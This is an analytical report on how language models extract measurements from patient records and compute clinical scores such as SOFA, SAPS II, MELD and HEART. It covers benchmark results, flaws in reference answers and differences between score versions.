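Some of the one-shot models' errors on mean arterial pressure may not be real errors. The records' variable list includes MBP, presumably the mean pressure reported by the monitor, but the reference answers use the calculated mean instead. If the two differ by more than 5%, a model that reasonably copied the lowest MBP entry would be marked wrong.

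The coma scale shows the effect of written steps more clearly. For SOFA, models write the lowest mark for each of the scale's three parts, and Qwen gets each one right about 98% of the time. For SAPS II, models write only the worst combined value, and Qwen's accuracy falls to 75%. Llama 70B's falls from 98% to 70%. Having to combine the parts without writing them down probably causes much of this drop, although the two prompts differ in other ways and the SAPS II reference program may combine the parts differently.

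High accuracy can also be misleading. Llama 70B and Qwen gave the highest temperature correctly in 93% and 95% of records, but the 5% tolerance is almost 2 degrees at 37 °C, so nearly any reading from the day would pass. For the drug norepinephrine, Llama 70B scores 87.5% and Qwen 87.4%, which suggests that both mostly write zero, the right answer for every patient who doesn't receive the drug. The fine-tuned model does little better, at 91%, its lowest figure for any first-day SOFA input. Most of its wrong doses must still fall in the right range of the scoring table, because its cardiovascular subscore is 98.5% accurate.

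A second test, using much shorter texts, also found that models were better at copying values than combining them. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) used vital signs from 200 patients in MIMIC-IV to test 17 models separately on retrieving a value, doing arithmetic, comparing values and counting entries. The comparison questions included finding the time of the highest or lowest reading, which is close to finding a worst value. Most models retrieved single values with more than 85% accuracy, but some scored below 15% on comparison and counting. The texts averaged between about 550 and 1,500 tokens, depending on the format, so these errors occur even in short records.

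Nguyen and colleagues also found that further training on medical data could make a model more than 30% less accurate with numbers than the model it started from. Me-LLaMA may be an example, since it finds the highest creatinine in 67% of records, compared with 89% for Llama 8B.

### Did the models misread bilirubin?

Bilirubin is an exception to the pattern. Like creatinine, it comes from a blood test, and SOFA uses its highest value, yet every one-shot model gets it right in at most 30% of records. The most likely explanation is that most records contain no bilirubin result, and that the program behind the reference answers then uses a default of 1, a normal value, which the models aren't told about.

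Two details suggest that the reference calculation fills in a default value when a record has no bilirubin result. For the 75-year-old man, it gives platelets as 310.0 and creatinine as 0.4, but bilirubin as 1 with no decimal point, as if a programmer had typed it in. Also, four of the five one-shot models score between 26% and 30%, though they differ widely in ability elsewhere. If they were misreading results, the stronger ones should do better. Their scores should be similar if they can only be right when a result exists, because each score would then be close to the share of records that have one.

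Comparing the SOFA and SAPS II prompts comes close to a natural experiment. The worked example in the SOFA prompt gives a bilirubin of 1.8, which looks like a real measurement. The SAPS II example gives 1, so models can pick up the default from it. Bilirubin accuracy rises from 30% to 77% for Llama 8B, from 26% to 88% for Me-LLaMA and from 18% to 69% for DeepSeek. Llama 70B and Qwen improve less, to about 40%.

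Other inputs also seem to have defaults. Two of the worked examples, for different patients, contain an oxygen pressure or ratio of 770. A patient breathing at normal sea-level air pressure, which is 760 mmHg, could not have a blood oxygen pressure of 770. Gaps in the data are common. Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026), whose *EHR-MPC* system simulates sepsis treatment using records from eight hospitals, note that SOFA's components may be "only partially and irregularly observed".

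Staniek and colleagues describe carrying a missing value forward from the previous day and otherwise using 0, but they don't mention a default of 1. The bilirubin row therefore probably measures whether a model guessed an unstated convention, and the fine-tuned model's 99.9% partly reflects 15,000 chances to learn it. A wrong guess usually doesn't change the score, because 0 and the default of 1 both give 0 points, so Qwen's liver subscore can be right in 90% of records.

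### When the order of operations changes the score

Even a reader who overlooks nothing can end up with the wrong worst value by taking the steps in the wrong order.

In SAPS II, the worst heart rate of the day is the one that scores the most points, which isn't always the one furthest from normal. If a patient's rate ranges from 45 to 165, the worst value is 165, because the table gives 7 points for 160 or more and 2 points for 40 to 69. If the lowest rate had been 38, it would be the worst value even though 165 is further from normal, because anything below 40 gets 11 points. A reliable method is to look up the points for the lowest and highest readings and keep the larger number. Readings in between can't score more, because the points only rise towards either end of the scale.

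The written format in the sepsis study puts the worst heart rate before its points, so a model has to work out the points before it writes the value. When a patient's heart rate stays in the normal range all day, no reading is worse than any other. The woman in the SAPS II example has early readings of 84 and 79, both worth 0 points, and the reference answer lists 79 as the worst. A model that answered 84 would get the points right and the value wrong. This may be one reason why Qwen gives the correct heart rate in only 44% of records but the correct points in 68%.

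The oxygen ratio must be calculated from an oxygen pressure and an oxygen fraction recorded at the same time. Suppose a ventilated patient has two blood tests. The first shows an oxygen pressure of 100 while the patient breathes 80% oxygen, and the second shows 150 on 50% oxygen. The ratios are 100 / 0.8 = 125 and 150 / 0.5 = 300. The lowest ratio is 125, which scores 3 points in the SOFA table. Combining the lowest pressure with the lowest fraction, which come from different tests, gives 100 / 0.5 = 200, which scores 2.

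Mistakes with the coma scale can instead make a patient look sicker than the record shows. Suppose a patient's marks for eye opening, movement and speech are 4, 6 and 1 in the morning and 2, 6 and 4 in the evening. The sums are 11 and 12, so the lowest is 11, which scores 2 points. Taking the lowest mark for each part before adding gives 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, which scores 3 points even though the patient's sum was never 9.

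The direction of each error is predictable:

- min(P) / min(F) ≥ min(P / F), where P is the oxygen pressure and F the oxygen fraction. The shortcut can make the lungs look better than they were, but never worse.
- min(e) + min(m) + min(v) ≤ min(e + m + v), where e, m and v are the three coma scale marks. The shortcut can make the patient look less conscious than they were, but never more.

The template that Staniek and colleagues use takes the shortcut in both cases. It states a "minimum PO2" and a "minimum FiO2" and divides them, and it adds up the lowest mark for each part of the coma scale. If the two invented cases above were the same patient, the errors would cancel:

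| | Calculated at each moment | Calculated the template's way |
|---|---|---|
| Respiration | ratio 125, 3 points | ratio 200, 2 points |
| Central nervous system | coma scale 11, 2 points | coma scale 9, 3 points |
| Sum of the two | 5 | 5 |

The 75-year-old man's coma scale value is correct. His lowest marks for eye opening and movement are 4 and 6, the highest possible, so they can't have varied, and his lowest sum is 11. His oxygen ratio is less certain because the template's result is exactly 200, the limit. If he was breathing even slightly more oxygen than the template used when the pressure was 100, his true ratio was below 200, and with respiratory support he should have 3 points instead of 2.

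A model that paired the readings correctly would therefore sometimes count as wrong in this study, and the fine-tuned model's near-perfect scores show that it learned the template's method. The two methods give different points more often when the oxygen setting and coma scale scores change more within a day, so stable patients are mostly unaffected.

### Wrong days, corrected results and units

The records in the sepsis study cover exactly 24 hours, so the models never had to choose the right day. A real hospital record covers the whole stay, and choosing the wrong day can cause a large error. One human scorer's SOFA total was off by 11 points for this reason.

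Tests on longer histories suggest that time windows are hard for models too. *ESL-Bench* (2026) has 10,000 questions about the health histories of 100 synthetic people, each covering one to five years of device readings, examinations and events. Systems that queried a database answered 48–58% of the questions correctly, compared with 30–38% for systems that searched text passages. *ESL-Bench* attributes the remaining failures mainly to difficulty matching data from different sources and lining up time windows with events, rather than to difficulty understanding language.

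Corrected results cause a problem specific to worst values. Suppose a laboratory reports a platelet count of 12 because the blood clotted in the tube, and a repeat test an hour later shows 180. The first result is worth 4 points and the second 0. Faulty measurements and typing errors are often extreme, so a search for the worst value tends to find them. A careful doctor would discard the 12, but nothing in the entries of the sepsis study's records marks a later result as replacing an earlier one.

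Those entries also have no units. Many laboratories report bilirubin in micromoles per litre, and a result of 20 in that unit is about 1.17 mg/dl, which scores 0 points. A reader who takes it for 20 mg/dl would score it 4. Some hospitals record the oxygen fraction as 50 and others as 0.5, and confusing the two changes the oxygen ratio by a factor of 100. Units can be unclear in rule tables too. The SAPS II table that Staniek and colleagues print gives heart rate per second instead of per minute.

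One remedy is to make the model state the unit. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a model a list of the inputs a calculator needs, with the permitted units, and have it return each measurement with its unit. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model matched the reference on 97.5% of inputs. That accuracy is still too low for a calculator with many inputs. Their calculators need about six on average, and if errors were independent, all six would be right in 0.975⁶ ≈ 86% of cases. The notes are also short, about 600 tokens on average by Nguyen and colleagues' count, so this is mainly a test of extraction.

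### Aggregation over long texts

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of the same name that tests aggregation directly. In its synthetic part, each text is a long list of short items, such as phone messages or news headlines, each with a date and a user. The model must answer questions such as how many messages are spam, or whether a topic became more common after a certain date. Each item is easy to classify, but the answer depends on most or all of them. A count that is off by one gets 75% of the marks, and one that is off by two gets 56%, so the scores below are somewhat higher than plain accuracy would be.

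| Score by length of text, in tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.5 | 24.7 | 17.3 |

Every model in the table gets worse as the text gets longer. To test whether misclassifying items caused this, Bertsch and colleagues reran four models with the correct label printed next to each item. Scores rose by only 1 to 11 points, so most of the difficulty is in finding and combining the relevant items. A record of vital signs resembles the labeled version, because its entries already have names and values.

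Newer models do not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro scores far above Gemini 2.5 Pro on long texts, partly because it less often runs out of room while reasoning and returns nothing. But GPT-5.2 scores well below GPT-5 because it often declines to answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempts 32% of the questions and gets 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempts 83% and gets 45% of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore gives a wrong answer to about 15% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 46%. The benchmark ranks GPT-5 higher because it attempts more questions, but a hospital might well prefer a missing clinical score to a wrong one.

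*Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports a more recent test of GPT-5.4 on both kinds of task. It used new questions from OOLONG and from RULER, an older benchmark that consists mostly of finding specific items hidden in a long text. As the text grew from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens, the model's score stayed between 93% and 95% on RULER but fell from 72% to 48% on OOLONG. There were only 30 OOLONG questions at each length, so each OOLONG score has a sampling error of up to 9 points, but the decline agrees with the larger test. Neither test covers frontier models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better.

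The contrast between OOLONG and RULER suggests that the number of entries a model has to combine matters more than the length of the text. In most of RULER, the text grows while the number of relevant items stays small, whereas in OOLONG both grow. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tested models on listing a patient's current medications, supports this. Accuracy depended on the number of current drugs but not on whether the medication history covered 10 years or 25. Mistral-7B found 96% of the drugs when there was one and 24% when there were 11, while Llama-3.3-70B stayed near-perfect up to 16. The parallel is loose because *Serialisation Strategy Matters* attributes the decline to the effort of writing out a long list, which a clinical score doesn't require.

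Studies that sort real health records by length give a less clear answer. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that accuracy on clinical decisions fell steadily from the shortest records to the longest, and that models made less use of the relevant evidence as records grew. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used records of roughly 1,400 to 27,000 tokens and found that performance declined much more for some models than for others. But as the Finnish study points out, patients with long records tend to have more complicated illnesses, so questions about them may be harder for reasons other than length.

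The shorter inputs in the OOLONG table are the most relevant to clinical scores. An entry like "DBP at time -22.37: 49.0" takes roughly a dozen tokens, so a day with 500 entries would take about 6,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, the best models score around 90, while Llama 3 8B does little better than guessing. A record of several weeks in intensive care would be closer to the table's longer inputs, unless someone first extracts the right 24 hours.

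### Splitting the record into pieces

A model can also read a long text in parts. Sandlund trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to divide a document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens, and to merge their answers. On documents longer than 40,000 tokens, it scored about as well as GPT-5.4 did with the whole text. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) also reports evidence for this approach. GPT-5 scored 59 on OOLONG with the full text in its prompt and 72 when it worked as a coding agent.

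Splitting the work among several model calls doesn't help with every task. In *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records*, Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models on groups of 10 to 50 synthetic patient records, mostly 64,000 to 256,000 tokens in total. Performance declined with length, and splitting brought little or no gain. They designed most of the questions to be hard to split, for example by asking for the most similar subset of patients, which requires comparing every patient with every other.

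SOFA's inputs are much easier to divide. The day's lowest platelet count is the lower of the morning and afternoon minimums, and the day's urine total is the sum of the morning and afternoon totals. The oxygen ratio and the coma scale can also be divided if each part returns its lowest ratio and its lowest total coma score. If each part instead returns the lowest oxygen pressure, the lowest inspired oxygen fraction and the lowest score for each coma scale component, merging them reproduces the template's error.

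## Looking up points in a rule table

Suppose a model reads a bilirubin of 2.5 mg/dl correctly and gives the liver 1 point, when the original SOFA table gives 2. It may have recalled the table wrongly and put the cutoff for 2 points at 3.0 instead of 2.0. It may have used SOFA-2, in which 1 point is correct. Or it may have had the right table in its prompt but taken the points from the neighbouring range. Including the table in the prompt makes up for poor recall, and naming the version prevents the wrong choice, but neither helps a model that misapplies a table it already has.

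Researchers can't tell from the subscore alone which of these went wrong, but they can narrow it down by asking the same question with and without the rule in the prompt. If including the rule removes the error, the model had misremembered the rule or chosen the wrong version. If the error persists, the model probably misread the record or misapplied the rule.

### Small errors at a cutoff, large errors inside a range

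An error in a measurement changes the points only if it moves the value across a cutoff. The 5% tolerance in the sepsis study can therefore mark a value wrong even though it gives the right points, or accept a value that gives the wrong points. If the true platelet count is 55 and the model uses 95, the error is 73%, but both counts score 2 points. If the true count is 98 and the model uses 102, the error is 4%, but the subscore drops from 2 to 1.

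The risk also depends on the width of the range. Suppose patients' values are spread evenly over a range of width L and a model's reading is too high by δ, which is less than L. The reading crosses the next cutoff with probability δ / L. The 2-point range for bilirubin is about 4 mg/dl wide, so an error of 0.1 mg/dl changes the points in 2.5% of cases. The 1-point range is only 0.8 mg/dl wide, so the same error changes the points in 12.5% of cases.

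Published copies of the SOFA table also differ on values that fall exactly on a cutoff, such as the 75-year-old man's oxygen ratio of 200. The table below compares the original, as reprinted in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, with SOFA-2 and the copy on MDCalc, a medical calculator website.

| Value | Original table | MDCalc's copy | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets 50 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
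| Oxygen ratio 300 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilirubin 12.0 | no points given | 4 | 3 |

The original table has no entry for a bilirubin of exactly 12.0 because its last two ranges are 6.0–11.9 and above 12.0. A model could reasonably give 3 points or 4, and whether a test marks the answer correct depends on which score its programmer assigned to 12.0.

### Adding the rule to the prompt

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used test built on 55 medical calculators. Each case has a patient note and a question, such as "What is the patient's APACHE II score?" Point-based scores must match the correct answer exactly, while results from equations must be within 5% of it. In the standard version, the model has to recall the rule for each calculator.

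Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, made the test open-book by adding each calculator's specification to the prompt: its formula or scoring rules, its inputs and their units. The two models tested, GLM-4.6V and GLM-4.7, are mid-range systems from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| Percentage correct | Cases | Without the rule | With the rule | With the rule and extra guidance |
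|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 |

Extra guidance on which hospital visit to take values from and what order to work in made almost no difference. The gains from giving the models the rule itself, 30 and 50 percentage points, are far too large to be chance, but not having to recall it may not explain all of the improvement.

Both models could run Python code, though neither was told to. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did so even without the rule, which would explain why it beat its successor by 16 points in that condition. The models also ran in different harnesses, the software that passes prompts to a model and runs its tools. The difference between their gains is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves.

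Besides supplying the rule, the open-book prompt included instructions to list every input with its unit and note any that were missing, which could improve accuracy by itself. The specification was the benchmark's own program code, so it also determined which version of the rule to use and reproduced some of the benchmark's errors. The gain reflects all of these differences, as well as the model not having to recall the rule. Krohn-Grimberghe doesn't report scores and equations separately, so the gain for tables like SOFA's could be larger or smaller than the overall gain.

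Krohn-Grimberghe also estimates that a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, would reach 94.7–97.4% with the rule. This is not a measured accuracy. GPT-5.2-Thinking, with web search and other tools, attempted only the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V had got wrong with the rule and the extra guidance, and it solved 140 of them. The estimate adds these to the 902 that GLM-4.6V had got right:

- (902 + 140) / 1,100 = 94.7%
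- (902 + 140 + 19 + 10) / 1,100 = 97.4%

The second line also counts 19 cases in which the benchmark seemed to be at fault and 10 ambiguous ones. Both figures are based on the assumption that GPT-5.2-Thinking would solve every case the weaker model solved, which Krohn-Grimberghe acknowledges may not be true. If GPT-5.2-Thinking missed 3% of those 902 cases, the lower figure would fall to about 92%. Letting any model retry only the failed cases would also raise the combined score, even if that model was no better than the first.

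*Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Models received the correct inputs for all 1,100 cases, so reading the note was no longer the main difficulty. Adding the formula raised accuracy from 29% to 72% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and from 50% to 83% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Models given the formula also saw the whole note instead of its first 250 words, but this probably explains only a small part of the gains, because lengthening the note from 120 to 250 words in a separate comparison added 4 to 12 percentage points.

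The two models got 28% and 17% of cases wrong even with the formula and every input in the prompt. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had the models write programs from the same texts. In the errors the researchers sampled, the programs either converted units that needed no conversion or took points from the range next to the correct one.

Adding a rule to the prompt can also introduce errors. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the 55 formula texts they had prepared and found that 28 were wrong or incomplete, including ten that could not have produced the benchmark's answer. They corrected the texts and reran the tests. The misprinted age points in the SAPS II prompt are the same kind of error.

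### Recall in frontier models

The best evidence on recall in current frontier models comes from rules that are not clinical scores. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian medical policy, such as which patients qualify for a subsidised drug or a free vaccine. Without being shown the rule, the models' accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.1%, though Epstein ran it through different software.

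Each model also answered the questions with the relevant clause in the prompt. In 791 cases, a model got a question wrong in at least one of the two conditions. In 684 of these (86%), it was wrong without the clause and right with it. In 81 it was wrong both times, and in 26 it was right only without the clause.

Recall probably causes a smaller share of the errors in clinical scores than in Epstein's questions. Most of Epstein's questions require little calculation, and the clause in the prompt was the exact passage Epstein had used to write the answer. A model given a SOFA table has more left to work out, and the sepsis study shows that models can fail at this step.

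### Errors with the table in the prompt

In that study the one-shot prompts already contained the rule tables, so failure to recall them can't explain the low scores. The coagulation subscore is the simplest lookup because it depends on one number and one row. Llama 70B gave the right platelet count in 96.6% of records but the right coagulation points in only 76.1%. It therefore had the right count but gave the wrong points in at least 20% of records, compared with at least 31% for Llama 8B and at least 9% for Qwen3.6-27B. In a few of these cases, the count may have been slightly wrong but within the 5% tolerance, and close enough to a cutoff to change the points.

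The layout of the tables may have made the lookup harder. Staniek and colleagues pasted in the SOFA table as wiki markup and the SAPS II table as source code for LaTeX, a typesetting language. In LaTeX, ampersands separate columns, and many cells of this table are empty, so a model has to keep track of the ampersands before an entry to tell which measurement it belongs to. Llama 70B copied the worst sodium value correctly in 89% of records but gave the right sodium points in 58%. A plain list of ranges for each variable would be easy to test and might help a good deal.

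### MELD and CKD-EPI

Some of the best-known medical formulas exist in several versions. MELD, the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, ranks patients who are waiting for a liver transplant. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reprints the version that MedCalc-Bench uses, known as MELD-Na. Its first part is

MELD = 10 × (0.957 ln(creatinine) + 0.378 ln(bilirubin) + 1.120 ln(INR) + 0.643),

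where INR measures how slowly the blood clots. The bracket is rounded to one decimal place before the multiplication. If the result is above 11, a second step adjusts it for sodium, but a sodium of 137 leaves it unchanged. MELD 3.0, published in 2021, has different coefficients, takes account of the blood protein albumin and adds 1.33 points for women.

For a patient with a creatinine of 2.0, a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5, a sodium of 137 and an albumin of 3.5, MELD-Na gives 22 for either sex. MELD 3.0 gives 22 for a man and 24 for a woman, so a test that used only male patients like this one would not show the difference between the two formulas.

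The CKD-EPI equations estimate how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. The 2009 equation raises the estimate by 15.9% for patients recorded as Black, and the 2021 equation leaves race out. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives 63 if he is Black and 54 if he isn't, while the 2021 equation gives 58 in both cases. An estimate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so if this man is Black, he could be diagnosed with it under the 2021 equation but not the 2009 one.

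Ocampo Osorio and colleagues compared MedCalc-Bench's 55 calculators with current guidelines and flagged 16 for an outdated version, a questionable use or a doubtful coefficient. Current guidelines have replaced four of these, but the benchmark still counts the old results as correct, so a model that recalls the newer formula can be marked wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe lists such conflicts as one of the three main kinds of error models make when they aren't given the rule, but doesn't count them.

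Corrections to the benchmark can change which version of a score counts as correct. Krohn-Grimberghe's corrected code replaces MELD-Na with MELD 3.0. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputes the answers with a language model instructed to search the web for the current formula. Accuracy figures from different editions of MedCalc-Bench may therefore reflect different rules.

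### What SOFA-2 changed

SOFA-2 changes every row of the table, including the oxygen and bilirubin thresholds. The table below draws on Ranzani and colleagues for the new score.

| | Original SOFA | SOFA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Platelets, for 1, 2, 3 and 4 points | below 150, 100, 50, 20 | at most 150, 100, 80, 50 |
| Coma scale, for 2, 3 and 4 points | 10–12, 6–9, below 6 | 9–12, 6–8, 3–5 |
| Norepinephrine alone, for 2, 3 and 4 points | none, up to 0.1, above 0.1 | up to 0.2, up to 0.4, above 0.4 |
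| Urine | total over the day | ml per kg per hour, over 6 to 24 hours |
| Dialysis for kidney failure | not in the table | 4 points |

For a patient on 0.15 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, the cardiovascular subscore is 4 in the original SOFA and 2 in SOFA-2. If a model used SOFA-2 for the first day and the original for the second, it would report a 2-point rise in a patient whose condition hadn't changed. If the patient also had a suspected infection, that rise would be enough to wrongly label them as having sepsis.

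The urine rule in SOFA-2 also requires the reader to find the patient's weight and the time of each urine entry in the record. A daily total may be too coarse, because a patient can pass almost no urine for eight hours and still reach a normal total by the end of the day.

The 75-year-old man from the sepsis study weighs 62.8 kg. On the first day his urine output averages 1,095 / (62.8 × 24) = 0.73 ml/kg/h, which scores 0 unless it was much lower for part of the day. On the second day it averages 0.10 ml/kg/h, which scores 3. He would get a fourth point if he needed dialysis or met the criteria for it. His other subscores stay the same, so his total rises from 5 to 8 instead of 9, and the label is still "sepsis".

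One of SOFA-2's footnotes could change both totals, and a model given only the main table would miss it. The man scored full marks for eye opening and movement but the lowest mark for speech, as we would expect if a breathing tube kept him from talking. When a doctor can't assess all three parts of the coma scale, SOFA-2 uses the movement mark alone. If he had a tube, he would get 0 points for the nervous system instead of 2, and his totals would be 3 and 6.

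Ranzani and colleagues found that, among 289,000 intensive care patients, SOFA-2 gave the same total as the original SOFA for 49%, a lower total for 40% and a higher one for 11%. The choice of version seems to have much less effect on whether patients reach the sepsis threshold of 2 points. In *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, 96.8% of patients reached it under both versions, 2.2% only under the original, and none only under SOFA-2.

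### Which version do models use?

No published study seems to have tested which thresholds a model applies when a user asks for a SOFA score without supplying a table. Staniek and colleagues put the original table in their prompt, so their results don't answer the question. A model is more likely to use the original thresholds than those of SOFA-2, because textbooks and papers have reproduced the original since 1996, while SOFA-2 appeared online only on 29 October 2025. A model whose training data end before that date cannot have learned SOFA-2. Epstein reports a loosely similar pattern in a few questions about the health of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, where models' wrong answers followed an older rule, another country's rule or the rule for the general population.

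For now, doctors would usually want the original SOFA thresholds. MDCalc's *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* advises that SOFA-2 should not replace established tools such as the original, since the major critical care guidelines have not yet adopted it. They may do so later, and a model could then keep using the old table without any sign of it in the answer.

A few invented patients would be enough to test which version of the table a model uses. One could have a bilirubin of 2.5, a platelet count of 60 and an oxygen ratio of 250. The original SOFA table gives these values 2, 2 and 2 points, and SOFA-2 gives them 1, 3 and 1. If the model applied the table correctly, its subscores would show which version it had used. Totals are less useful because the differences can cancel. For example, the platelet count and oxygen ratio together score 4 points in both versions.

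### From a point total to a risk of death

SAPS II has a final step that SOFA lacks, the formula that converts the total S into a probability of dying in hospital:

logit = −7.7631 + 0.0737 × S + 0.9971 × ln(S + 1)

probability = e^logit / (1 + e^logit)

The logit can be any number, and the second line turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The 70-year-old woman in the worked example has a total of 37:

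- 0.0737 × 37 = 2.727
- 0.9971 × ln(38) = 3.627
- logit = −7.763 + 2.727 + 3.627 = −1.409
- probability = 0.244 / 1.244 = 0.196

Any error in the total changes the probability this formula gives, whereas a rule table can still give the correct points for a wrong input. A total of 38 would be within 5% of the correct one and pass the study's test, but the resulting probability of 0.213 would be 8% too high and fail.

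The one-shot models' probabilities matched the record in only 2% to 6% of cases, compared with 99% for the fine-tuned model. This was almost inevitable, since no one-shot model had the right total in more than 14% of records. Derivation correctness is more informative because it starts from the model's own total. The logit followed from that total in only 2% to 17% of records. The probability followed from the model's own logit much more often, 86% of the time for Llama 70B and 95% for Qwen.

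Qwen could do the second step, even though it involves an exponential, but not the first. Part of the reason may be that the first step subtracts two numbers of similar size. For the woman, it subtracts 7.763 from 6.354. If a model's estimate of 6.354 is 1% too high, the logit is off by 4.5%, which is almost the whole tolerance. When the total is near 52, the logit is close to zero, so even a small rounding error can exceed the tolerance.

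Staniek and colleagues see the fine-tuned model's success as evidence that it learned to compute a non-linear function from examples. A simpler possible explanation is that it memorised which logit goes with which total. SAPS II totals are whole numbers from 0 to 163, so there are only 164 possible logits, and the common ones must appear many times among 15,000 training examples. Testing the model on totals missing from its training data would help to distinguish the two explanations.

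### When a diagnosis overrides the table

In the second version of the 75-year-old man's record, lymphoma, liver disease and kidney replacement therapy overrode the measurements. Staniek and colleagues took these exceptions and others from the literature:

| Diagnosis code or treatment in the record | Subscore |
|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease, stage 3, 4 or 5 | renal 2, 3 or 4 |
| Dialysis or other kidney replacement therapy | renal 4 |
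| Leukaemia or lymphoma | coagulation 4 |
| Moderate to severe liver disease | liver 2 |
| Dementia | nervous system 2 |

The exceptions depend on the version of the score. Dialysis overrides the original SOFA table but is an ordinary entry in SOFA-2. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress*, a commentary on the revision, notes that the scoring of patients on long-term dialysis used to vary with local practice or the doctor's judgement.

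Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned a model on records with these exceptions and gave the other models a new one-shot prompt. The table shows the percentage of first-day SOFA totals that were correct, next to the earlier results.

| | Llama 8B | Me-LLaMA 8B | DeepSeek | Llama 70B | Qwen3.6-27B | Fine-tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without exceptions | 11.1 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 23.6 | 44.1 | 97.9 |
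| With exceptions | 15.2 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 40.7 | 97.9 |

The fine-tuned model handled the exceptions without losing accuracy, although it had seen them only in examples. Exceptions don't explain most of the gap between 98% and 41%, because the one-shot models' totals were already poor without them, and three of the five models did slightly better with them.

The new worked example probably caused some of these changes. Llama 8B calculated the respiratory subscore correctly 61% of the time, up from 22%, though none of the exceptions affects respiration. Unlike the old example, the new one shows an oxygen pressure of 770, apparently the default for a missing value. A model could score better by copying this default, which is unrelated to diagnoses.

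The one-shot models also had little chance to learn the exceptions. Their prompt never stated them, and its single example was a man on dialysis with lymphoma and kidney failure. His platelet count of 49 would normally score 3, but the example gives 4, so a model could infer that lymphoma raises the coagulation subscore. His urine output was zero, which scores 4 renal points anyway, so the example doesn't show that dialysis or kidney disease matters. It also doesn't mention liver disease or dementia. The experiment therefore shows that these models didn't guess rules they hadn't been told. Staniek and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to test prompts that state the exceptions, though a list of five rules would fit easily.

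They also tested whether the fine-tuned model could extend an exception to codes it hadn't seen. They invented exceptions, such as a lung disease code that raised the respiratory subscore to 4, and assigned them to records at random. Some codes appeared only in the test. The totals still followed from the model's subscores in every case, including the 42% of records in which an exception changed the total.

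The first letter of each code was enough to identify the organ, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Lung codes began with J, kidney codes with N, coagulation codes with D, liver codes with K and heart codes with I. A model that learned only that J means 4 respiratory points would score the new lung code J44.9 correctly. The codes in the real exceptions are less regular. Those for severe kidney disease, for instance, include both 585.6 and 403.91. Staniek and colleagues did not hold back any of the real codes for the test.

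## Missing findings and whether a score can be determined

Hospital records often lack some of the inputs a score needs, and the 75-year-old man's record probably has no bilirubin result. Without a default value, a reader could give the liver 0 points, ask for a blood test, or check whether the result could change anything.

"Absent", "normal" and "unknown" mean different things. A finding is absent if the clinician recorded that the patient doesn't have it, as in "no hemoptysis" (the patient isn't coughing up blood). A measurement is normal if the recorded value falls in the range that scores no points, such as a bilirubin of 0.8. An input is unknown if the note doesn't mention it, and it could then score any number of points the rule table allows.

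Software can easily treat a finding that the record doesn't mention as one the patient doesn't have. Zitnik Lab's *Clinical Calculators Tools*, made for AI agents, includes a calculator for the bleeding-risk score HAS-BLED. It requires the patient's age but makes high blood pressure, kidney disease and past bleeding optional. If the code gives an omitted input 0 points, a patient whose record doesn't mention past bleeding gets the same points for that item as a patient who has never had a bleed.

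### When a missing input can't change the category

Doctors usually act on a risk category, not the exact total. The HEART score for chest pain gives 0 to 2 points each for the patient's history, electrocardiogram (ECG), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high.

Suppose the note gives everything except troponin. If the other four parts add up to 2 points, the total is between 2 and 4, which could be low or moderate risk. If they add up to 0, the total is between 0 and 2, and the risk is low whatever the troponin result.

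| Points without troponin | Possible totals | Possible categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | low |
| 1 | 1–3 | low |
| 2 | 2–4 | low or moderate |
| 3 | 3–5 | low or moderate |
| 4 | 4–6 | moderate |
| 5 | 5–7 | moderate or high |
| 6 | 6–8 | moderate or high |
| 7 | 7–9 | high |
| 8 | 8–10 | high |

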